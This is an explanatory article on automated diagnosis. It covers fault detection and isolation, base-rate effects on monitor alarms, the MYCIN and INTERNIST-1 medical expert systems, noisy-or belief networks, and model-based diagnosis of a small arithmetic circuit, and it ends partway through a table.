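# Automated diagnosis: detecting faults and locating their causes in machines, software and AI systems

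## What automated diagnosis is

Automated diagnosis is the branch of artificial intelligence and engineering that uses observations of a system to work out whether it is behaving correctly and, if not, which part is at fault and how. The system may be a car engine, a power station, a spacecraft or a computer program. The word "diagnosis" and some of the field's early methods come from medicine, where physicians infer diseases from symptoms. The word can mean the activity or its result, so a mechanic's verdict that the starter motor has burnt out is also a diagnosis.

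Automated diagnosis therefore means determining whether any given system is behaving correctly and, if it is not, which part is failing and what kind of fault that part has.

### A car that will not start

A garage mechanic works through the same questions by hand. Suppose a driver turns the key and the engine does not start. The mechanic knows something is wrong before opening the bonnet, because the car should have started.

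Finding the faulty part takes more work. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) uses a simplified car in which one battery feeds the starter, the headlights and the rear lights, and gives rules that experience might suggest. If the engine does not start, the battery may be flat or the starter may be defective. If any of the lights are on, the battery is not flat. A mechanic who switches on the headlights and sees them shine therefore rules out the battery and turns to the starter. In a real car, a weak battery can power the lights but fail to turn the starter, which draws far more current. The reasoning follows a general principle from *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) that a good suspect explains the observed trouble without implying other trouble that was not observed. A flat battery fails this test because it would also have kept the headlights from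 shining.

The remaining task is to identify the kind of fault. The starter may have worn contacts, a burnt winding or a jammed gear, and each needs a different repair. If the garage always replaces the whole starter, the mechanic doesn't need to find out which fault it has.

Researchers call these steps detection, isolation and identification. *BRIDGE* (Travé-Massuyès and Escobet, 2019) defines detection as separating normal states from faulty ones, isolation (or localisation) as pointing to the faulty components, and identification as giving the type of fault. Isolation is much harder than detection because detection is a single yes-or-no decision about whether any fault is present, while isolation needs a separate decision for each possible fault (*Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, 2017). Ten parts that can each be sound or broken can fail in 1,023 different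 combinations. Much of the theory of diagnosis exists to avoid checking these one by one. The approach is to find conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working, and then use these to build candidates, which are sets of faulty parts that would explain the observations.

### Faults, failures and the parts to blame

A fault is a defect in a part, while a failure occurs when the system visibly doesn't do what it should. A car with a dead brake-light bulb has a fault the whole time it is being driven, but the failure occurs only when the driver brakes and the light doesn't come on.

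Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which tries to settle the vocabulary for computer systems. The fault becomes active when it produces an error, meaning a wrong state somewhere inside the system. Many errors never affect anything outside the system. For example, a program may compute a wrong number and then never use it. The *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) similarly treats a fault as a state and a failure as an event, and says a faulty vehicle may keep working, though somewhat less well.

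Control engineers use "failure" more narrowly. In 1997, Isermann and Ballé published the official vocabulary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. It reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption of a system's ability to do its job and uses "malfunction" for intermittent trouble. A car that starts on the second attempt has not failed in this sense, but it has in the broader sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, which covers any departure from correct service. The broader sense is more useful for programs and AI systems because their failures often vanish on the next run.

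Some failures occur without any broken part. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service may fail because its specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Every part may then pass its own test while the user gets the wrong result, and a diagnostician who only compares behaviour with the specification will find nothing wrong.

A component is the smallest part that a diagnosis can identify as faulty, such as a logic gate, a sensor or a statement in a program. How small that is depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. Hamscher and Davis point out that it is equally valid to describe the same digital device with its chips as the components or with the logic gates inside them. The choice changes the list of possible faulty components but not the method of diagnosis. A garage treats a starter motor as one component, whereas the motor's manufacturer would want to know about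 the windings. Avižienis and colleagues stop subdividing a system when further structure can't be discerned or isn't of interest. They also define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide which cause to call the fault.

The search starts with a symptom, which is a disagreement between a prediction and an observation, or between two predictions. If a car's fuel gauge indicates that the tank is near empty, but the distance driven since the last fill suggests it is half full, something is wrong, even though nobody has looked into the tank. The gauge or the odometer may be broken, or there may be a leak.

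### Where diagnosis stops

Often the observations fit several possible faults, and someone has to choose what to check next. This step is called test generation. Struss defines it formally as finding an input to the system for which two hypotheses about the fault predict observations that cannot both occur. Switching on the headlights is such a test, since they will stay dark if the battery is flat and shine brightly if the starter is defective. Sounding the horn afterwards would add little if it runs off the same battery. Designers can do this analysis before the system is built, to find out whether its planned sensors could distinguish every fault of interest from normal behaviour and from the other faults. Engineers call this property diagnosability.

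Repair follows diagnosis. When a mechanic only has to replace the broken part, isolating the fault is enough to determine the repair. In other systems, choosing a remedy requires further reasoning. Struss gives the example of a power network, where operators open and close breakers to keep electricity flowing around a disturbance long before anyone removes its cause. They need to know roughly where the fault is, and then plan which breakers to switch.

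Prognosis predicts faults that have not yet happened, for example by estimating how many more cold mornings a battery will survive. Failure-modes-and-effects analysis, a related exercise at the design stage, reasons in the opposite direction from diagnosis. The engineer supposes a fault and works out what it would do, for instance whether any single broken part could keep an aircraft's landing gear from extending. Reasoning from the effect back to the part, as diagnosis does, is harder because many different faults can produce the same effect.

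### Three sources of knowledge

A mechanic needs to know something about cars to find a fault in one. A diagnostic program also needs knowledge of the system it diagnoses, which can come from experts' experience, a description of how the system should work, or recorded examples of its behaviour.

Experience usually takes the form of rules like those for the car. They are quick to apply, and experts can state them without a full theory of the machine. Struss shows how they can fail by adding a second battery to the car, so that one feeds the lights and the other the starter. Bright headlights are then no evidence about the starter's power supply, and the rule that clears the battery can give a false answer. The rule depended on the first car's wiring but didn't say so. Experience also takes time to gather. Struss notes that nobody who buys the latest car would agree to wait a year for a repair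 while the workshop sees more of them. For aircraft and nuclear power plants, nobody wants to gain experience by waiting for faults to happen.

The alternative is to start from a system description, an account of how the parts connect and how each should behave. Much of the literature calls this description a model and the approach model-based diagnosis. Hamscher and Davis begin with the observation that it is easier to find out why something has stopped working if you know how it was meant to work. Given a description of the car with two batteries, a program can derive that working headlights no longer rule out a fault in the starter's battery. The program needs no earlier case of the same fault, and it can be used on another machine once someone supplies a description of that machine.

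The weakness of this approach is that the description can be incomplete. Hamscher and Davis examined several diagnostic programs of their day and found that many shared the same assumptions, including that components have no hidden internal state and that the account of how components interact is complete and correct. A chafed cable that touches a car's bodywork violates the second assumption. It creates an electrical path that appears in no wiring diagram, so a program that relies on the diagram will look for the fault among parts that are sound. Hamscher and Davis considered generating and testing hypotheses about simple devices a solved problem by 1987, and thought the open problems lay in these assumptions.

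A machine-learning program can learn to diagnose faults without an expert or a wiring diagram. It takes records of the system's behaviour, which people have labelled as sound or as showing a particular fault, and learns to sort new records in the same way. But faults are rare in well-built machines, so there are few examples to learn from. In the competition for diagnostic programs run by the research conference DX (2026), entrants who tackled the industrial steam boiler had to find faults in sensors, actuators and other equipment. They received only a qualitative description of the process and archived data from fault-free and attack-free operation. Another benchmark, on the fuel turbopump of a rocket engine, also lacks data from faulty runs, and the organisers withdrew it for the year while they worked on new data and a simulator. A program also has no category for faults missing from its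 records, such as the chafed cable if it has learnt only from flat batteries and dead starters.

Each source has different weaknesses, so combining them is attractive. Researchers from symbolic reasoning, machine learning and control engineering met at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl in January 2024 to discuss how to do so, as *Fusing Causality, Reasoning, and Learning for Fault Management and Diagnosis* records. Researchers have since begun using language models too. In *36th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems*, Quinones-Grueiro, Biswas and Pill (2025) list work that uses these models to detect faults directly and to write system descriptions, which takes human engineers a long time.

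### Who works on it

AI researchers in the field have met every year since 1989 at a workshop known as DX, short for diagnosis. Its scope was broad early on. Provan (1994), in *CFP*, the call for papers for the fifth meeting, asked for work on neural networks and software debugging as well as logical and probabilistic theories. In 2024 DX became a full conference and expanded to cover resilience, which is a system's ability to keep operating when something unforeseen happens. The community is small. Pill, Natan and Wotawa (2024), in *35th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems*, count 45 submissions for 2024, and the following year's meeting drew 24. The applications range from heat pumps and drones to radiotherapy machines.

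Control engineers call the subject fault detection and isolation, or FDI. Their approach grew out of control theory and statistics, while that of the DX researchers grew out of logic and search. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet compare the two traditions. An FDI engineer typically writes equations for the normal behaviour of the whole plant and treats a fault as a deviation in one of its parameters or signals. A DX researcher describes each component separately, on the condition that it is working normally. For example, if an adder is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs. This condition makes it easy to stop assuming that a component works, one component at a time. The FDI equations are better suited to quantities that change continuously, such as the level of water in a tank. Even in the 2000s each group still found the other's concepts and procedures obscure, though they had the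 same goal. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet show that under certain assumptions the two groups' methods reach the same diagnoses.

Software engineers form a third group. They have always had to find the faulty statement in a failing program, which they mostly call debugging, and they have developed their own automatic methods for it. Their work is becoming less separate from that of the other groups. At DX in 2024, Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa presented a paper on the similarities between a standard way of isolating faults in hardware and one for locating them in programs.

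### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Detecting the fault was the easy part of diagnosing the car, but detection is much harder in a system that runs many thousands of times and rarely goes wrong.

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, and that a monitor detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of sound runs. When the monitor raises an alarm, the chance that there is a fault is about 4.5%, though many people would guess near 95%. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 2% of the 99,900 sound runs, or 1,998. So 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real.

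The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. Write P(fault | alarm) for the probability of a fault given an alarm. Then:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / [P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) + P(alarm | sound) × P(sound)]

With the monitor's numbers, the probability of a fault given an alarm is 0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999), or about 0.045. The 95% figure is the probability of an alarm given a fault. People who mistake it for the probability of a fault given an alarm ignore how rare faults are. This error is called the base-rate fallacy.

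Better detection barely helps. If the monitor caught every fault, the share of real alarms would rise only to 4.8%. Lowering the 2% false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, it has to fall to roughly the rate of faults, here about 1 sound run in 1,000, and for nine in ten to be real, it has to fall to about 1 in 9,500. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits them. The same arithmetic holds for any monitor of rare failures.

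It also makes test results easy to misread. Developers often test a monitor on a collection in which half the runs are faulty, because they need enough faults to measure anything. In such a test, 98% of this monitor's alarms would be real. When the same monitor goes into service, only 4.5% of its alarms are real, because a much smaller share of the runs is faulty.

False alarms take time to check. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, warns that frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a monitor or switch it off. In its example, 1% of network traffic is hostile and the monitor is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

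An alarm of this kind is still useful. The odds of a fault were 1 to 999 before it sounded and are about 1 to 21 afterwards, which justifies a closer look but not shutting down the plant. If a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability of a fault rises to about 69%. That independence is hard to achieve. Two monitors that read the same faulty sensor will tend to be wrong together, in which case the second alarm adds very little information.

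## MYCIN and its successors: medical diagnosis from expert knowledge

A physician who suspects a blood infection usually has several pieces of inconclusive evidence and must choose a drug before the laboratory can identify the microbe. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that advised on these cases. It first dealt with blood infections and later with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

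MYCIN is the classic example of a program that diagnoses from experts' experience. Its possible diagnoses are a fixed list of 120 organisms, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its developers' book on the project. In the first day or two of a severe infection, the evidence rarely singles out one organism, so MYCIN, like a physician, tries to choose drugs that work against all the most likely or most dangerous ones.

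### Rules and the questions they lead to

The medical knowledge came from specialists in infectious disease, and programmers wrote it down as if-then rules. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, counts 200 rules in the original program, and the number had grown to almost 500 by 1978. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one that amounts to this:

> If the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

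Gram-negative bacteria are those that do not keep the colour of a standard laboratory dye, and *Bacteroides* is a group of bacteria that normally live in the gut.

The program works backwards from the conclusion it needs to establish, a procedure called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects every rule whose conclusion bears on an organism's identity, including this one. To apply this rule, the program needs the organism's reaction to the dye, its shape and whether it requires oxygen. For each of these, it looks for other rules that could supply the answer, and those rules have conditions of their own. When no rule can supply an answer, the program prompts the physician for it, and if the physician doesn't know either, it ignores the rule that needed the answer. The program skips any rule with a condition already found to be false, which keeps its questions relevant. Once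 the physician has entered that the organism is rod-shaped, for example, MYCIN doesn't try a rule for streptococci, which are round.

In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man whose blood culture has grown a gram-negative rod. After about fifty questions, MYCIN lists *E. coli* and three related possibilities and recommends gentamicin, which covers all four. At any question, the physician can type WHY to see the rule the program is trying to apply, and type it again to see what that rule is for.

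### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by that of the least certain condition. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the organism's shape and dye reaction but only 0.7 certain that it grows without oxygen. The rule then supports *Bacteroides* with strength 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. MYCIN treats anything at or below 0.2 as not known.

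When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the program combines them as

a + b(1 − a)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1.

The formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence, so the combined certainty can easily become too high. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the group's book, describes how quickly the total approaches 1. Ten rules, each with a factor of 0.3, give a total of 0.97, which is far too high if all ten reflect the same underlying fact.

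MYCIN at first added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, so the program would drop a conclusion that nearly all the evidence supported. In about 1977 van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths. With this formula, the same evidence gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

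The group started with Bayes' rule but moved to certainty factors, which leave out how common each organism is. This does little harm when there are many possible organisms and each is improbable, but MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where at least one answer starts with a probability of 50% or more. A high factor could also mean either that an organism was probable or that it was too dangerous to overlook. For example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

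In 1979 two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact values of the rules' certainty factors mattered. They rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. A single antibiotic works against many organisms, so a program can name the wrong organism and still choose a suitable drug. The rounded factors were good enough for choosing treatment, but they would have been less reliable for a task that required the single best diagnosis.

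### The blinded test of 1979

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with physicians on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked had chosen hard-to-diagnose cases from hospital records. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually been given, this made ten prescriptions per patient.

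Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while the human prescribers failed to cover one seven times, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis.

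The judges often disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done. The other four wanted a second drug too and marked the program's choice as unacceptable. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, so the test shows that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, not better. The test also measured the choice of drugs rather than the diagnosis behind it, and the rounding experiment on the same ten cases showed that one can change without the other.

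### Why no ward used it

MYCIN never went into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the group's book, attributes this mostly to practical problems. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Most physicians were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and felt no need for advice.

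Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. The project's two infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the program's medical knowledge was hard to find. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made MYCIN's recommendations badly out of date.

The group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around the working day of a cancer clinic, where physicians already filled in a form by hand at each visit. ONCOCIN replaced the form with a similar-looking screen that took five to seven minutes to complete, and it recommended treatment based on the entries. The clinic began using the program in May 1981.

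### Diseases that cover the findings

Critics also faulted MYCIN's reasoning about patients with more than one disease, a common complaint that Finin and Morris (1988) repeat in *Abductive Reasoning in Multiple Fault Diagnosis*. Each MYCIN rule adds to the score of a particular conclusion, but no step checks whether the leading conclusions together explain all of the physician's observations.

One fix was to store, for each disease, a list of the findings it can cause, rather than rules that lead from evidence to disease. A finding is anything a physician can observe, such as a fever or a blood-test result. The program then looks for diseases that would account for the patient's findings. Philosophers and AI researchers call this reasoning abduction. Finin and Morris stress that it needs knowledge of causes. A mechanic may use the rule that a knocking engine indicates bad timing, but the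 knocking does not explain the bad timing, because the bad timing causes the knocking.

A team at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 in the same decade as MYCIN and applied this approach to all of internal medicine. The computer scientist Harry Pople worked on it with Jack Myers, a prominent physician whose expertise it was meant to capture. The program chose the disease that best explained the findings, set aside those it accounted for, and did the same with the rest.

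In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982), Miller, Pople and Myers reported a test of the program on 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The cases belong to a series that researchers now also use to test language-model systems. In each case, an expert discusses the patient before a pathologist reveals the answer. INTERNIST-1 did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians but worse than the expert discussants, and Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not yet reliable enough for clinical use. The test measured diagnostic accuracy by comparing diagnoses with correct answers, which the MYCIN test lacked.

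Dealing with one disease at a time can lead a program astray. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, a rash, joint pain, a headache and nausea, and there are three possible diseases:

- Disease A causes fever, cough, rash and joint pain.
- Disease B causes fever, cough and headache.
- Disease C causes rash, joint pain and nausea.

A program that starts with the disease explaining the most findings will choose A. It then needs B for the headache and C for the nausea, and ends up with all three. But B and C together explain all six findings, so there is no reason to suspect A.

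The set-covering theory of diagnosis avoids this mistake by judging whole sets of diseases. Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, traces the theory to work by James Reggia and others in 1983. A set of diseases is a candidate if it covers the findings, meaning that every observed finding is an effect of at least one disease in the set. In a common version of the theory, the diagnoses are the minimal candidates, those from which no disease can be removed without leaving a finding unexplained. Here {B, C} is minimal and {A, B, C} is not.

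However, the explanation with the fewest diseases is not always the most probable. Suppose a patient's findings could come from either one disease that affects 1 person in a million or a combination of two unrelated diseases that each affect 1 in 100. About 1 person in 10,000 has both common diseases, so the pair is 100 times as likely as the rare disease, before accounting for how likely each explanation is to produce the findings. A program needs probabilities to choose between such explanations.

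### A network of probabilities

A second repair, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985, reissued 2013), brought probability back by giving the factors an exact probabilistic meaning. The paper argues that reasoning under uncertainty needs nothing beyond probability. Shortliffe, who had helped create the factors, later came to favour belief networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. He and Heckerman recommend them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

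QMR-DT is a network of this kind, built from the disease profiles of INTERNIST-1. Shwe and Cooper (1990, reissued 2013) describe it in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*. Its upper layer has 534 diseases and its lower layer has 4,040 findings, with 40,740 links from diseases to the findings they can cause. INTERNIST-1 had used a scale from 1 to 5 to grade how often a disease produces a finding. Randolph Miller, one of its main developers, supplied a probability for each grade, from 0.025 for the lowest to 0.985 for the highest. The starting probability of each disease came from the records of about 192,000 hospital patients.

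Often several diseases can cause the same finding. If ten diseases can cause a cough, a complete table would need a probability of coughing for each of the 1,024 combinations of those diseases. QMR-DT needs only ten numbers, one for each disease, because it uses a rule called noisy-or. This rule assumes that each disease the patient has can cause the finding independently of the others, so the finding is absent only if none of them causes it.

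Heckerman (1989, reissued 2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, explains the rule with two diseases. Let p₁ be the probability that the first disease causes a cough when it is the only one present, and p₂ the same for the second. For a patient with both:

P(cough | both diseases) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.5, the probability that neither disease causes a cough is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the patient coughs with probability 0.9.

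MYCIN's formula is algebraically identical to noisy-or, so it also gives 0.9 (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). But MYCIN uses the formula to combine evidence for one conclusion, while noisy-or combines the causes of one finding. The difference matters when the program reasons from the finding back to its causes. Suppose 1% of patients have the first disease and 2% have the second, independently of each other, and nothing else causes a cough. By Bayes' rule, a patient who coughs has about a 45% probability of having the first disease. If a test then shows that the patient has the second disease, the probability of the first falls to about 2%, because the second disease already explains the cough. In MYCIN, evidence for one conclusion lowers the score of another only if someone has written a rule for it.

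This approach requires a lot of computation. With 534 diseases there are 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations, and Shwe and Cooper calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them all. Heckerman found a much faster method for this kind of network. Absent findings add little work, because the program can calculate separately for each disease how likely it was to leave all of them absent. Each additional finding that is present doubles the work. With nine present findings, a Macintosh II usually finished in under a minute.

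Shwe and Cooper's two test cases had 50 and 51 findings present, too many for the probabilities to be calculated exactly. Their program estimated them by drawing random sets of diseases and giving more weight to sets that predicted the findings well. After 64 hours of computing, it ranked the three diseases that pathologists had found in one patient highest, each with a probability of at least 95%. The other patient had five diseases, and only two of them ranked in the top four. The program gave secondary pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the lungs caused by another disease, a probability below 0.1% and ranked primary pulmonary hypertension first. QMR-DT treats diseases as independent of one another, which may well explain the error.

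### How patients differ from machines

Physicians and engineers both infer hidden causes from what they can observe, allow for several causes at once, and choose tests by what they could learn from the results. Both also consider the expense of a test, but in medicine the test can burden the patient as well. Lucas notes that some medical tests cause discomfort or even carry a risk of death, so physicians usually start with harmless ones. Finin and Morris describe MEDAS, a program for hospital emergency rooms that weighed what each question might reveal against the expense, delay and discomfort involved.

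But while an engineer can look up a circuit's correct output in its design document, physiologists have had to work out the body's normal behaviour by studying it, and their account has gaps. Lucas found that methods that start from normal structure and behaviour had only limited use in medicine. Medical programs mostly rely on knowledge of diseases and their effects.

What counts as normal in a patient is also a matter of statistics, whereas an adder in a circuit that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is simply wrong. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test to include 95% of healthy people, so 1 healthy person in 20 falls outside it. A healthy person who has 20 such tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result if the results are independent.

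A technician who suspects a circuit board can swap in a good one and see whether the failure disappears, but a physician can't replace a patient's liver to test a diagnosis. The closest equivalent is to try a treatment and watch the patient, which is slower and harder to interpret because many patients recover without treatment.

Medicine has a great advantage because human bodies are built alike, so what physicians learn from one patient helps with the next. Over generations they have compiled catalogues of diseases, while no such catalogue exists for the faults of a newly designed machine. *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes a network in the style of QMR-DT for a medical messaging service, with more than 50 doctors assessing its contents. Its developers planned to cover about 40,000 conditions, a figure they took from the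 World Health Organization's classification.

Programs that work from experience depend on a catalogue of this kind. MYCIN cannot name an organism that is missing from its list of 120, however strong the evidence, and may instead name one that resembles it. If no combination of known diseases explains a finding, a set-covering program may show that something is missing, but not what. MYCIN's rules also do not help an expert work out the effects of a new fault. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the rules leave out many of the causal mechanisms that connect evidence to conclusions, and contrasts them with a circuit diagram, which can serve many purposes. Lucas argues that diagnosis of a new device has to start from its design.

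## A small arithmetic circuit: diagnosis from a description of the design

In 1987, one issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* carried two papers on finding faults from a system's design alone. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) set out a logical theory. The researchers reached the same central result independently, and both papers use the same small circuit, which Davis had introduced earlier.

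The circuit has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Its five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The wires X, Y and Z carry the multipliers' results to the adders, and F and G are the outputs.

| Component | Should compute | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures the two outputs and gets F = 10, which is wrong, and G = 12, which is right. Nobody has yet measured the wires inside.

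### From one wrong output to four candidates

If M1, M2 and A1 all work, F has to be 12. It is 10, so at least one of the three is faulty, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

Reasoning backwards from the wrong output gives a second conflict. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and since X and Y add up to 10, Y must be 4. If M3 also works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working. M2 is not part of this conflict, because the value of Y was calculated from F without assuming that M2 works.

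A candidate must contain at least one member of each conflict. GDE builds its candidates one conflict at a time. It starts from the assumption that nothing is faulty, which the first conflict refutes, and replaces it with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. A1 and M1 also belong to the second conflict, so {A1} and {M1} stand. {M2} does not account for the second conflict, so GDE adds each member of that conflict to it in turn. It discards {A1, M2} and {M1, M2}, because A1 or M1 alone would do. Four minimal candidates remain:

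- {A1}
- {M1}
- {A2, M2}
- {M2, M3}

Each of the five components can be working or faulty, which gives 32 combinations, and 27 of them are still candidates. The four minimal candidates represent all 27, because adding another faulty part to a candidate always gives another candidate. This compact representation lets GDE handle several faults at once. Earlier programs of this type mostly assumed a single fault, in which case the candidates are the components that appear in every conflict.

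### Why a correct output is evidence

Without the measurement of G, a single fault in A1, M1 or M2 could explain the error in F. But M2 feeds both adders. If it were the only faulty part, it would have to output 4 to make F equal 10, and then G would also be 10. The correct value of G rules out M2 as the only faulty part, just as working headlights ruled out a flat battery in the car that would not start.

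G = 12 does not prove that M2, M3 and A2 all work. M2 may be outputting 4 while either A2 adds 2 too much or M3 outputs 8. A faulty part can also give the right answer for some inputs. De Kleer and Williams mention an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, whose output is stuck at 1 and is therefore correct whenever its input is 0. This is why GDE never clears a component merely because a prediction that relied on it came true.

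### Reiter's definition

Reiter put this reasoning into logic, so that it applies to any system that someone can describe precisely. A diagnostic problem consists of a system description SD, a finite set of components and a set of observations OBS. The description uses a special predicate, AB, for "abnormal". For a multiplier m, it contains the rule

MULTIPLIER(m) ∧ ¬AB(m) → out(m) = in1(m) × in2(m)

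which means that a multiplier that is not abnormal outputs the product of its inputs. The rule leaves open what an abnormal multiplier does, so it may output anything. Other sentences describe the wiring, for example that the output of M1 is an input of A1. Reiter writes rules of the same form for a human heart, which normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute.

Something is wrong if SD and OBS contradict the assumption that no component is abnormal. A diagnosis is then a minimal set of components Δ for which

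SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) for every other c}

is consistent. In other words, the contradiction disappears once the components in Δ are assumed to be faulty and all the others to be working. Reiter keeps the word "diagnosis" for minimal candidates, while GDE also counts the larger ones.

Reiter's main theorem states that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Assuming that everything outside Δ works leads to a contradiction exactly when a whole conflict lies outside Δ. So a diagnosis Δ must contain at least one component from every conflict, and because it is minimal, it contains no components that are not needed for this.

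The mathematics is the same as in the set-covering theory of medical diagnosis, with conflicts in place of findings. Here, however, a program derives the conflicts from the design without using a list drawn up in advance.

No program can solve every problem the theory covers, because Reiter uses first-order logic, in which no procedure can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Reiter therefore puts the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. For digital circuits, a program can always check consistency given enough time, because the check amounts to solving Boolean equations.

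### The hitting-set tree and its flaw

To find the minimal hitting sets, Reiter's procedure grows a tree. It labels the root with any conflict and draws one branch for each member. At the end of each branch, it assumes that the components on the path from the root are faulty and asks a theorem prover whether the rest can all be working. If they can, the path is a candidate. If they cannot, the prover returns a new conflict, and the tree branches again. For the arithmetic circuit, the tree can look like this:

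```
{A1, M1, M2}
 ├─ A1 → candidate {A1}
 ├─ M1 → candidate {M1}
 └─ M2 → {A1, A2, M1, M3}
          ├─ A1 → closed, contains {A1}
          ├─ M1 → closed, contains {M1}
          ├─ A2 → candidate {A2, M2}
          └─ M3 → candidate {M2, M3}
```

The procedure finishes each level before starting the next, so it finds single faults first, then pairs, and can stop when larger combinations seem too improbable to pursue. It also needs only a few of the conflicts. In another of Reiter's examples, a circuit that adds binary digits, the tree uses two of the 12 conflicts.

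Each call to the prover takes a lot of computation, so Reiter added rules for cutting unnecessary parts of the tree. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that these rules can delete a correct diagnosis. Their example has the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, and its minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. Two paths lead to {a, b}: a then b, and b then a. Reiter's procedure keeps the first and closes the second as a duplicate. Later the prover returns {b}, which shows that the root's label {a, b} was larger than necessary. The procedure then cuts off everything below a, including the only remaining copy of {a, b}.

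Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a graph in which both paths lead to the same node. Cutting one path leaves the node in place as long as the other still reaches it. The flaw only appears when the prover returns non-minimal conflicts, which GDE was designed to avoid. The flaw would have been hard to notice in use, since a technician who receives a list of candidates can't tell that one is missing.

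### Choosing what to measure next

Four minimal candidates are too many to act on, and the technician could now measure X, Y or Z. To compare these options, GDE records every value it can derive for each wire, together with the components that the value depends on:

| Wire | Value | Follows if these components work |
|---|---|---|
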